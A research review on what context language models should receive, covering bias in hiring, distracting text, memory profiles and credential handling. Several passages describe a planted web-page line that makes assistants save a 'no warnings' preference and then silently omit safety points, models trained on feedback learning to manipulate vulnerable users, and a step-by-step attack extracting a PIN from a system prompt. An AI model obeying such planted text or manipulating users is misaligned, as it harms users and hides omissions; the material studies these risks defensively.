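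A model can also add clues of its own. Leininger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several Qwen 3 models write résumés from 30 anonymous German job profiles, each paired with 40 names. They then removed the names and contact details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to tell from word frequencies alone whether the original name was male or female. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time on GPT-4o mini's résumés, 87.7% on Gemini's and 67.0% on those by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

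The word that best indicated gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more in résumés written for women. In résumés for men, GPT-4o mini used the gendered word *Fachmann* more, and Gemini used *Profi* more. The neutralising step had merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form, but the choice between that pair and *Fachkraft* still indicated gender. The same method could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, and its accuracy was between 50% and 52% for these three models.

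The classifier learned from labelled examples, which an employer's screening model would not have, and Leininger and colleagues did not test any hiring decisions. Still, their result matters for agents that work in several steps. If one model summarises an application with the name visible and software deletes the name before a second model scores the summary, the summary's wording may already reveal the trait. The software therefore has to remove the name before the first model reads the application.

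### Inferring a trait and using it

A model that can identify an applicant's background when asked may still not use it when scoring the application. Chen and Xiao tested both identification and scoring, and found that scores hardly changed with the applicant's background. Any effect shared by the minority backgrounds, relative to the Anglo one, was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

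Their comparisons of pairs of résumés at first seemed to show the opposite. When the prompt forbade ties, the models appeared to select minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, equivalent to winning about 28% of head-to-head contests. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent penalty disappeared.

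When forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models mostly picked whichever came first. They also preferred résumés with a neutral extra passage to résumés with any of the five backgrounds, including Anglo. These slight preferences count as full wins in a forced choice but would count for nothing if the models could call a tie. Chen and Xiao conclude that the 0.39 is an artefact of the test. That seems right as a criticism of audits, but an employer who demands a strict ranking would subject real applicants to the same arbitrary choices.

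Tan and colleagues did find gaps when ties were allowed. Across 18 models, the best- and worst-treated of eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points in how often their résumés beat an unmarked version. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. Chance would not produce such a similar order across models. Some markers, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to the job, but when the stated languages were the only difference, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

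The design of the résumés may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and Xiao's candidates met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, so those models' yes-or-no decisions could not reveal a preference. Tan and colleagues gave each candidate small weaknesses so that a marker could help as well as hurt. A slight preference matters most for borderline applicants, and Chen and Xiao's test included few of them.

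Models may also assume a trait when the text offers no evidence for it. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 neutral questions and told them to infer who had written each one. One model inferred from "What should I know before going on a cruise?" that the writer was a well-off, educated white woman from a city. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, but GPT-5 almost always declined. High rates partly reflect following instructions, since the prompt asked for guesses. An instruction to abstain when there was no evidence eliminated almost all guesses about gender and race.

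Panda and colleagues then compared three models' plain answers with the answers they gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The plain answers were closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 on a measure where typical distances were around 0.9. A hidden guess might not be the cause, because stating an unexpected gender could prompt remarks that a plain answer would lack. If the models do rely on a hidden guess, deleting the user's gender leaves them assuming a default one, which for most of these models was male.

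### Anonymous companies

The same problem arises when the hidden identity belongs to a company. Researchers who test financial agents on past data worry that a model will remember what happened next, so they sometimes disguise the companies. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks asking them to predict which of two firms would grow revenue faster. The agents could search only filings from before a cutoff date. In half the runs, software replaced the names and other identifiers but kept the dates and figures.

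Ye separately showed each model three disguised passages per company and asked it to identify the firm.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised companies identified | 65.6% | 79.2% |
| Correct predictions with names | 36 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Correct predictions without names | 31 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Average tool calls with names | 26.8 | 22.6 |
| Average tool calls without names | 31.3 | 28.9 |

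Qwen's accuracy fell from 75% to 65% without company names, but a difference of five tasks could easily be chance, and DeepSeek's accuracy stayed at 60%. The clearer effect was that both agents made more tool calls. Removing the names also did little to stop the models from using what they remembered about the companies, because they could identify most of them anyway.

Ye expected the names to draw each agent towards the company whose later revenue it remembered better. Qwen showed no clear shift, and DeepSeek spent relatively less of its search on that company. In a follow-up, Ye put one company's future revenue into the prompt. In 17 tasks, the final answer moved between the two versions of the task towards the company whose figure was in the prompt, and in four it moved away. It remains unclear how the agents used facts they remembered, but a fact placed in the context plainly influenced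 their answers.

### Hiding the name or telling the model to ignore it

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, the advantage was still 0.137 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

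Removing the name reduced the female advantage by 0.135 points, nearly all of it. This was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so without it the prompts were identical and any remaining difference was noise. Identical prompts received different scores in 17% of pairs, even on the setting meant to make output repeatable. The experiment confirms that deleting a name removes its effect, but it doesn't test whether proxies would bring the bias back.

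Deletion also caused unexpected refusals. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder for a private person. The researchers attribute the refusals to a clash with the model's safety filter and had to leave GPT-4o out of the comparison. A developer who adds a privacy filter should check that the model still performs its task.

Anonymity can have unintended effects on human recruiters too. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French public employment service programme that randomly assigned volunteer firms to receive résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

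Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. The firms volunteered, and those that did may well have already been inclined to treat minority candidates favourably. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from making allowances, such as forgiving a gap in employment when the applicant belonged to a group that finds it harder to get work. The experiment doesn't show what compulsory anonymity would do at firms that discriminate against minorities, where hiding names could well help.

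Recent models may resemble the French volunteers, since the slight racial preferences described earlier mostly favour minority candidates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the oldest model favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, but the models from 2024 onward favoured women or showed no gap. Deleting names would remove any such advantage, which suits an employer who wants equal treatment but not one who hopes to hire more women.

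### Removing the trait inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can instead let the model read everything but interfere with how it represents the trait. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding that instructions against bias were unreliable. Such instructions kept the gaps near zero when the hiring prompts were short and simple. However, adding realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced the gaps of up to 12 percentage points mentioned earlier, in favour of Black and female candidates.

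With Meta's company description, for example, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points under the same instructions. Removing the description's language about diversity made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminated the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned with the top-10% rule. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

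Their alternative edits the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text as it passes through the network's layers. For race, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts about Black and White people and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, rescale the result by how much each number normally varies, and shorten it to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the groups differ.
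3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. When the model is in use, replace each activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The term *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the race direction. If one group's average position is 5 and the other's is 1, the midpoint is 3, so the formula sets every activation's position to 3 and leaves its other components unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

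In the four open-weight models the researchers edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also greatly reduced a gap based on college affiliation, a proxy for race, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from different data. Before the edit, when given no names, the models had favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet can't normally make this edit, because it has no access to the activations.

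Later work has found mixed results. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a gender direction from Mistral-7B cut the rate of gender-tagged recommendations by 0.169 and left the rate of race-tagged ones almost unchanged, but the edit had much less effect in other combinations of model and trait. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that changing the neurons tied to explicit mentions of race altered behaviour more than changing those tied to indirect cues, apparently because other parts of the network can compensate for changes to the indirect-cue neurons. Karvonen and Marks may have avoided this problem by editing every layer at once.

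Removing a single direction also has a mathematical limit. If one group's activations form a ring around the other's and both groups have the same average, subtracting the averages gives no direction to remove, but distance from the centre still distinguishes the groups. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) develops a method that also removes such patterns. The researchers tested it on short biographies by training new classifiers to recover the person's gender and profession after the edit. With the older language model BERT, the method preserved roughly 13 to 18 percentage points more accuracy on profession than competing methods did at about the same level of erasure. The proxy problem still reappears inside the model, because gender and profession are correlated and erasing everything that predicts gender tends to destroy information about profession.

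### What the weights already contain

A model's weights are the numbers fixed during training, and they store what it has learned about the world. Removing text from the context doesn't change them. Deleting a randomly generated password still hides it, because the model has never seen it and can't infer it from the surrounding text. But the model may be able to infer a deleted race or company name, because it has already learned which colleges, clubs and revenue figures go with it.

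*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limit and proposes "least-privilege language models", which apply the principle to the computation inside the model. It defines privilege as the set of internal computations a request can reach. A monitor assesses each request, an allocator chooses a privilege level, and an enforcer applies it as the model runs.

The enforcer works on weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform activations from one layer to the next. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces and uses only the first *g* of them, so that *W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + … + *B*ᵍ*A*ᵍ. Lowering *g* removes some of the model's computations, and raising it restores them. The researchers train the pieces at full privilege and at randomly chosen lower levels so that the model still works when *g* is small. They report suppressing chosen abilities with limited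 damage to others.

The motivating example for this approach is dangerous biological knowledge, which most users never need. Hiring is harder because the knowledge that enables an unwanted inference is often knowledge the task requires. A model that has learned enough about Morehouse College to judge a degree from it has probably also learned that most students there are Black men.

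## Does extra context help or harm the answer?

Extra context often makes a model's answer worse, especially when it resembles the information the model needs. It can also make an answer much better or safer by supplying a fact that changes what the right answer is. Deciding whether to withhold the name on a job application is fairly easy, because few people think a name should affect the outcome, but the choice is harder for most of what an assistant might know about its user.

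### One irrelevant sentence

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of medical exam questions. In one case, the sentence was about an aunt whose parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers. The correct answer was "smudge cells", but Llama-3.1-8B switched to "teardrop cells".

A larger model wrote several candidate sentences for every wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that pushed that model most strongly towards a mistake. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the altered questions and found none in which the extra sentence changed the correct answer. The accuracy of nine open-weight models fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. This was a deliberate stress test, and the same models lost 7 to 13 points on an earlier, milder set of distracting sentences.

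Hong and colleagues then compared several ways of undoing the damage in three 8-billion-parameter models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Treatment | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-Meerkat-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting sentence, no remedy | 33.7 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant material | 33.2 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| Model rewrites the question first | 36.5 | 55.7 | 45.8 |
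| EXCISE blocks the sentence | 56.4 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Original question, no distracting sentence | 63.4 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

The instruction did not help. In one chain of reasoning, Llama wrote that the parrot was a red herring but still used it as a clue.

EXCISE blocks the model's access to each sentence in turn to find the one that most supports the current answer. That sentence might be a crucial symptom, so the method compares the model's internal representation of the sentence with that of the rest of the case and blocks the sentence only if the two match poorly. Sometimes it blocks real evidence, which lowered scores by 1.5 to 2.1 points on exam questions without a distractor. Finding the sentence requires access to the model's internals, but deleting it from the prompt worked as well as blocking it. A developer who already knows which sentence is irrelevant can therefore get the benefit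 with any model by deleting that sentence.

### Do stronger models cope better?

Researchers have studied how extra context affects answers since at least 2023, when Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven benchmarks, adding a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage written to look relevant without helping. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with the random document, 19.6% with the chat and 38.3% with the relevant-looking passage.

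The headline drop of up to 80% comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is that large largely because the paper averages scores with the harmonic mean. One very low score can lower that mean sharply, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages of the same scores, the drops are still large, at about 45% for this model and about 29% for Gemini.

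Lee and colleagues also included BBQ, a test of social stereotyping. Gemini's score on it fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with the lookalike passage, but only to 90.0 with the random document. They nonetheless present the larger drop as a sign that even random text can make a model misbehave. As in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, a model can show a bias with fuller prompts that it doesn't show with clean ones.

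Giving a model tools raised its scores when the context was clean but lowered them when noise was added. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to agents accepting whatever their tools return and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

Other tests found less harm from extra context. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models solved short logic puzzles reliably after the researchers added 32 irrelevant rules, and gpt-oss-20b made no mistakes with 128. *QMFOL* (2026) reports relatively small drops in accuracy for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 20 irrelevant rules, but a 26% drop for Qwen3-32B.

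The type of distraction may explain much of the disagreement. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. Distractors that resembled the target problem did the most harm in analogy puzzles, where they suggested a competing rule. They did little harm in puzzles about chains of named things, because the names in the question identified the right chain. An email assistant that searches for "office move" and finds messages about two different moves faces the harder kind of distraction.

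Training can also reduce the harm from irrelevant context. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, states that factual scores fell by 30–40% when the prompt included irrelevant documents. Training on similar examples reduced the drop to 10%.

### The first few misleading pages

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) argues that removing half of the misleading documents usually won't remove about half of the harm.

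Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its context as it produces each word. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on a misleading page is unavailable to the right one. Let *p* be the proportion of the other pages that are misleading, and let *r* be how many times more attention a misleading page attracts than harmless filler. In a long context, the right page keeps roughly this fraction of the attention it would get if all the other pages were filler:

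1 / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

Suppose *r* is 30. If 10% of the pages are misleading, the right page keeps 1/3.9, or about 26%, of its attention. If all of them are misleading, it keeps about 3%. Most of the loss therefore occurs by the time 10% of the pages are misleading. Filtering out half of the misleading pages in the 10% case raises the figure only to 41%.

Accuracy followed a similar curve in experiments with open-weight models and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% of misleading documents caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. Filtering improved accuracy mostly because it shortened the context. Gao and colleagues conclude that keeping misleading documents out from the start matters more than filtering them later.

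### Length and old conversation

Long contexts can lower accuracy even when they contain nothing distracting. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space.

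Results varied widely among the commercial models of the time. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on a multiple-choice test and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics problems. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy as the context grew, and that both made least use of evidence near the middle.

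An agent's own history is one of the main things that make its context longer. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which three older models had to track things like budgets and stock. With the full history in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. When software replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The models' wrong answers stayed fairly consistent and coherent, so a monitor looking for contradictions would probably have missed the failure.

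*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found instead that shortening the history made the odds of success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds by about 0.64 with the full history and about 0.50 with a shortened one.

The two experiments removed different things. Şenol's summary came from a program that calculated the correct state, so it contained everything the next answer required. Mittal kept some carried-over state and a window of recent turns, so the agent's own earlier working could be left out. A developer who cuts off the oldest messages is doing something closer to what Mittal tested.

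### Rewriting the prompt before answering

A model can also do the editing itself. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed a method with two steps:

1. The model receives the original context *x* and writes a new version, *x*′, without the material that might distort the answer.
2. The model answers from *x*′ alone.

One version of the prompt asks the model to separate the useful text from the question and leave the user's opinion out of both. For example, a user might paste a contract clause and write, "I'm fairly sure this is unenforceable. Is it?" The second step would receive the clause and a neutral question. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) summarises the original experiments, in which rewriting improved results on factual questions, mathematics word problems and longer writing tasks that contained opinions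 or irrelevant information.

The weakness of rewriting is that the model has to read the distracting text to remove it. In the medical tests by Hong and colleagues, rewriting raised one model's score by 15.0 points and another's by only 2.8, and it took three to four seconds per question instead of a few hundredths of a second. Lee and colleagues tried three other methods that use a model to organise or refine its context. None helped much, and they sometimes discarded information the task required. A hostile instruction could also influence the rewriting. Ordinary program code avoids these problems if it can identify what to remove.

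Removing too much context can also make answers less accurate. Gupta and colleagues replaced an explicit detail in some problems with one the model had to infer from the rest of the prompt. The problems still had one correct answer, but accuracy on the puzzles about chains of named things fell from 91.3% to 54.4%. A filter that replaces "Dana" with "the colleague mentioned above" could plausibly reduce accuracy in the same way.

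### When a saved preference removes a warning

Many assistants save notes about their users and add them to the context of later conversations. The notes are usually true, and the user may have asked for them, so they don't look like distractions. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested how these notes affect the content of an answer.

The study used 100 scenarios involving everyday decisions about things like health, money, law and safety. In each, the assistant's memory contained a fact that created a risk, and the user asked a question without mentioning that fact. For example, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. Each scenario had two or three critical points that a good answer must include, which in the generator example were warnings about carbon monoxide. A model wrote the scenarios, a second model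 checked them, and Cahyono reviewed the final set.

Only the notes about the user's preferences or character changed between conditions. In one, the memory also included a note that the user preferred short, simple answers. In another, the user had earlier asked the assistant to summarise a web page containing a request for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. The assistant then wrote its own notes, which were in its memory when the later question arrived.

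Two other models graded each answer, and a critical point counted as missing only if both marked it absent. The table shows the percentage of answers that omitted at least one critical point.

| Model | Facts only | Saved preference for short answers | Line planted in a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% |
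| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% |

With the planted line, Gemini's entire answer about the generator was "Under an eave or awning." Gemini and DeepSeek saved the planted preference every time. Haiku never saved it, and GPT-6 Luna never saved the part about warnings, so a developer can evidently train or design a model to refuse to save it.

The models rarely disclosed that they had left something out. With the saved preference for short answers, 78% to 96% of the answers that omitted a critical point did not disclose the omission. For the three models affected by the planted line, the figure was 97% to 100%. These percentages are less certain than the omissions themselves, because the two graders often disagreed about whether an answer had disclosed the omission.

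Some omissions began with a remark rather than a request. In an unrelated chat, the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five then omitted critical points more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But only DeepSeek showed a clear increase compared with an otherwise identical chat without the remark.

Twenty of the scenarios were choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When memory held only the facts, the models almost never chose for the user. After reading the planted line, DeepSeek picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers, and Gemini did so in 80%.

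Most of the omissions happened because the answers were shorter. Across all the models, a saved cue about the user raised the omission rate by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. Brevity doesn't excuse the omissions, since Gemini included the instruction to keep the generator well away from the house in a 23-word answer.

Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder version of the test, in which the user's profile in memory described an anxious person who liked short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to omit important information and to say when details were missing. It cut Gemini's undisclosed omissions from 54% of answers to 5%, but the share of answers missing a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points without seeing the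 profile, then write a simple answer that included them. With this remedy, the share of answers missing a critical point fell to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. It works by withholding the user's preference from the step that decides what the user needs to know, which applies least-privilege context to part of the task.

The study did not show that the omissions harmed anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and planned what to do next, it made harmful or uninformed plans at about the same rate in every condition (20% to 23%). A capable model can use its own knowledge to fill gaps that a person with a generator may not be able to fill.

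### Agreement and invented traits

Profiles can also make a model agree with its user too readily. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with that history available. Overly affirmative answers generally became more common. Condensed memory profiles had the largest effect, increasing such answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also moved towards a user's point of view, but only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations.

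A profile may also contain things the user never said. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictitious users and set them six personalised tasks, including writing a dating profile, choosing a gift and describing the user's flat. An independent model then classified each claim they made about the user. For each of the 12 models, between 35% and 49% of the claims were stereotypes or inventions, and inventions were about three times as common as stereotypes.

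Some of those invented details come from the task itself. Three facts are not enough to describe a stranger's flat, and this kind of request produced unsupported claims 59% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing a gift. Invented details become a bigger problem when an assistant saves them. In a small trial with two fictitious users, most models kept adding inferred traits to their notes, typically 5 to 15 in each round of conversation, and some almost never removed one. The prompt told them to preserve earlier notes, so this trial probably overstates the problem.

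When a memory system saves a note, it can drop important detail as well as add false detail. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that shortens "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". They tested four memory systems and found that retrieving more notes for each question helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding more of the user's history to the context won't restore a detail that the system dropped when it wrote the note.

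### Does personal data help a model manipulate its user?

A model might use a profile of its user to choose arguments that would work on them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without them, it had no clear advantage over people.

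That doesn't quite show that the personal data made the difference, since one result can be statistically clear and the other unclear even if the true effects are similar. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study that tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, found that personalisation had only a small effect. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%, both much more than personalisation did. Withholding demographic data would probably remove only a small part of a model's influence on political opinions.

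*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to win approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average safety score would barely reflect this behaviour. Further safety training and screening the training data with a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

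The experiment used simulated users, and its training rewarded approval far more directly than a commercial developer should. But it shows how personal context could become dangerous when training rewards a model for exploiting it. Withholding a stored profile would remove some of the cues such a model could use, but the model could still use what users reveal in the conversation.

### Facts that change the right answer

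The case for giving a model personal information is strongest when the user doesn't know that a fact matters. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for an ordinary headache, but not for someone in late pregnancy or someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. A strict diet that an adult could try may be dangerous for a 14-year-old. In the United States, pleading guilty to a minor drug charge might be a sensible way for a citizen to avoid a trial, but it can lead to deportation for a non-citizen. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller needs a different reply if the person described suicidal thoughts the day before.

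In all these cases, the user could ask a clear question and get an answer that is correct for most people but harmful for them. Relying on users to mention the relevant fact puts the burden on the people least able to judge what is relevant. Cahyono's scenarios have the same structure. The user never mentions the garage, and an assistant that had forgotten it would have less reason to warn about it.

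*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu et al., 2025) measured this benefit with 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life. The researchers compared six models' answers with and without the user's background. Providing the background raised safety scores by 43.2%. Some personal details helped much more than others, so the researchers also built an agent that chose which ones to ask for. It improved safety scores by up to 31.6% after asking an average of 2.7 questions.

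Treating groups differently can also be correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that US law on compulsory military service applies to men but not women. A model that gives everyone the same answer about it will be wrong. They separate factual differences like this from value judgements, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist does more harm than calling a girl one. They wrote 16,000 questions covering both kinds of difference and tested ten models. Some existing methods for reducing bias made the models worse at recognising differences that mattered.

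This is a serious objection to withholding group membership everywhere. The audits described earlier mostly involve decisions where race or gender should make no difference, and their conclusions don't apply to medicine or law without a separate argument.

### A test of relevance

A designer can test each piece of information by asking whether a competent adviser would answer differently if it changed. The adviser might be a doctor, a lawyer or an experienced recruiter, depending on the task. The result depends on the question as well as the fact, so the same fact can be essential in one conversation and irrelevant in another.

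| The user's question | Fact the system could provide | Would a competent adviser's answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| What can I take for a headache? | The user is pregnant | Yes |
| How do I add up a column in a spreadsheet? | The user is pregnant | No |
| Where should I put my generator? | The user has an attached garage | Yes |
| Where should I put my generator? | The user prefers short answers | Only the wording |
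| Which applicants should we interview? | An applicant's name | No |

The adviser has to be competent because a model's own behaviour is a poor guide. Cahyono describes work by Kim and colleagues that counts a fact as critical if removing it reverses a model's decision. This test is easy to automate, but if a biased model changed its decision when an applicant's name changed, the test would count the name as critical. Cahyono also cites studies in which models gave less complete answers when the user seemed to be a layperson rather than a doctor. A competent adviser might explain things differently to a layperson but wouldn't leave out the danger.

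Style preferences affect only the wording, so the software can withhold them until the model has decided what the answer must contain. A preference that came from a web page rather than the user shouldn't enter the memory, however relevant it looks.

Applying the test to one fact at a time may miss facts that matter in combination, such as a medicine that is harmless alone but dangerous alongside another. Some part of the system also has to read the stored facts to decide which ones to pass on, and it may make mistakes. Wrongly withholding a favourite colour does almost no harm, but wrongly withholding a medication could injure someone, so a sensible filter would pass on medical facts for any health question even when their relevance is uncertain. If the system has no record of such facts, the assistant can ask whether the user is pregnant or taking other medicines before it recommends a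 painkiller, as a pharmacist would.

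## How can an agent use passwords and keys it never sees?

An agent can use a password it never sees if a credential broker holds the password and adds it to the agent's requests. A hijacked agent can still misuse the access the broker provides, so designers also restrict what each request may do and which tools the model can choose from.

### Why a secret in the context is at risk

A language model calculates the probability of each next token from everything in its context, so a password there can affect a reply that never mentions it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a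 number that differed from it in one digit. The attack on the remaining lists had four steps:

1. Put a candidate PIN into a copy of the system prompt.
2. Run the model over a list it has already produced, and record the logarithm of the probability it gives each token.
3. Average these values within each list, then add up the averages for about 20 lists.
4. Repeat with other candidates and pick the one with the highest total.

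The attack identified the right PIN out of 10,000 possibilities in 24 of 50 cases, and the right PIN was among the top five in 36 cases. Stronger instructions helped only partly. In an easier test, the attacker had a single list and chose between four PINs and no PIN, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Warning the model about a leakage audit reduced the attacker's accuracy from 79.2% to 44.0%.

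This is not yet a practical way to steal keys, because the attacker needs the model's weights and a close copy of the prompt, and real keys are much longer than four digits. The full attack recovered one of six PINs from a second small model and none of six from a third. But it shows that a filter on the model's replies can miss a leak, because none of these lists contained the PIN.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but a model shown two stories could identify which one went with a given word up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When told to avoid every association with the word, the models often wrote conspicuously far from it. One model hiding "patience" wrote about a man smashing a plate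 and driving too fast. A random key has no associated themes that could appear in a story, so this result matters more for confidential facts than for passwords.

The more ordinary risk is that a key gets copied. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that after a user pastes a key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original message doesn't remove those copies, and anyone who finds one can use the key if it is long-lived.

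### Keys that leaked through add-ons

Agent skills are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Agent software usually adds whatever a skill's code prints to the model's context, so debugging output can expose a key. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills and found that 520 leaked credentials. Console logs and similar output accounted for 73.5% of the accidental problems and affected 352 skills, about 2% of the sample.

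Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) later found far fewer cases in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They screened all 48,682 skills in another marketplace and confirmed only 22 cases in which a skill printed a real secret. They excluded masked values and variable names, whereas Chen and colleagues also counted skills that exposed a key only after reading hostile text. Accidental printing in normal use may therefore be quite rare.

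The best-documented case is a published skill for Google Workspace. A debugging line in its code printed the user's access token and a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens. The agent software then copied both into the context, where an attacker could ask for them. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in a sandbox with prompt injection, so this is a demonstrated exposure rather than a known theft. A broker would have prevented it by keeping the tokens at sign-in and giving the skill's code a useless placeholder to print instead.

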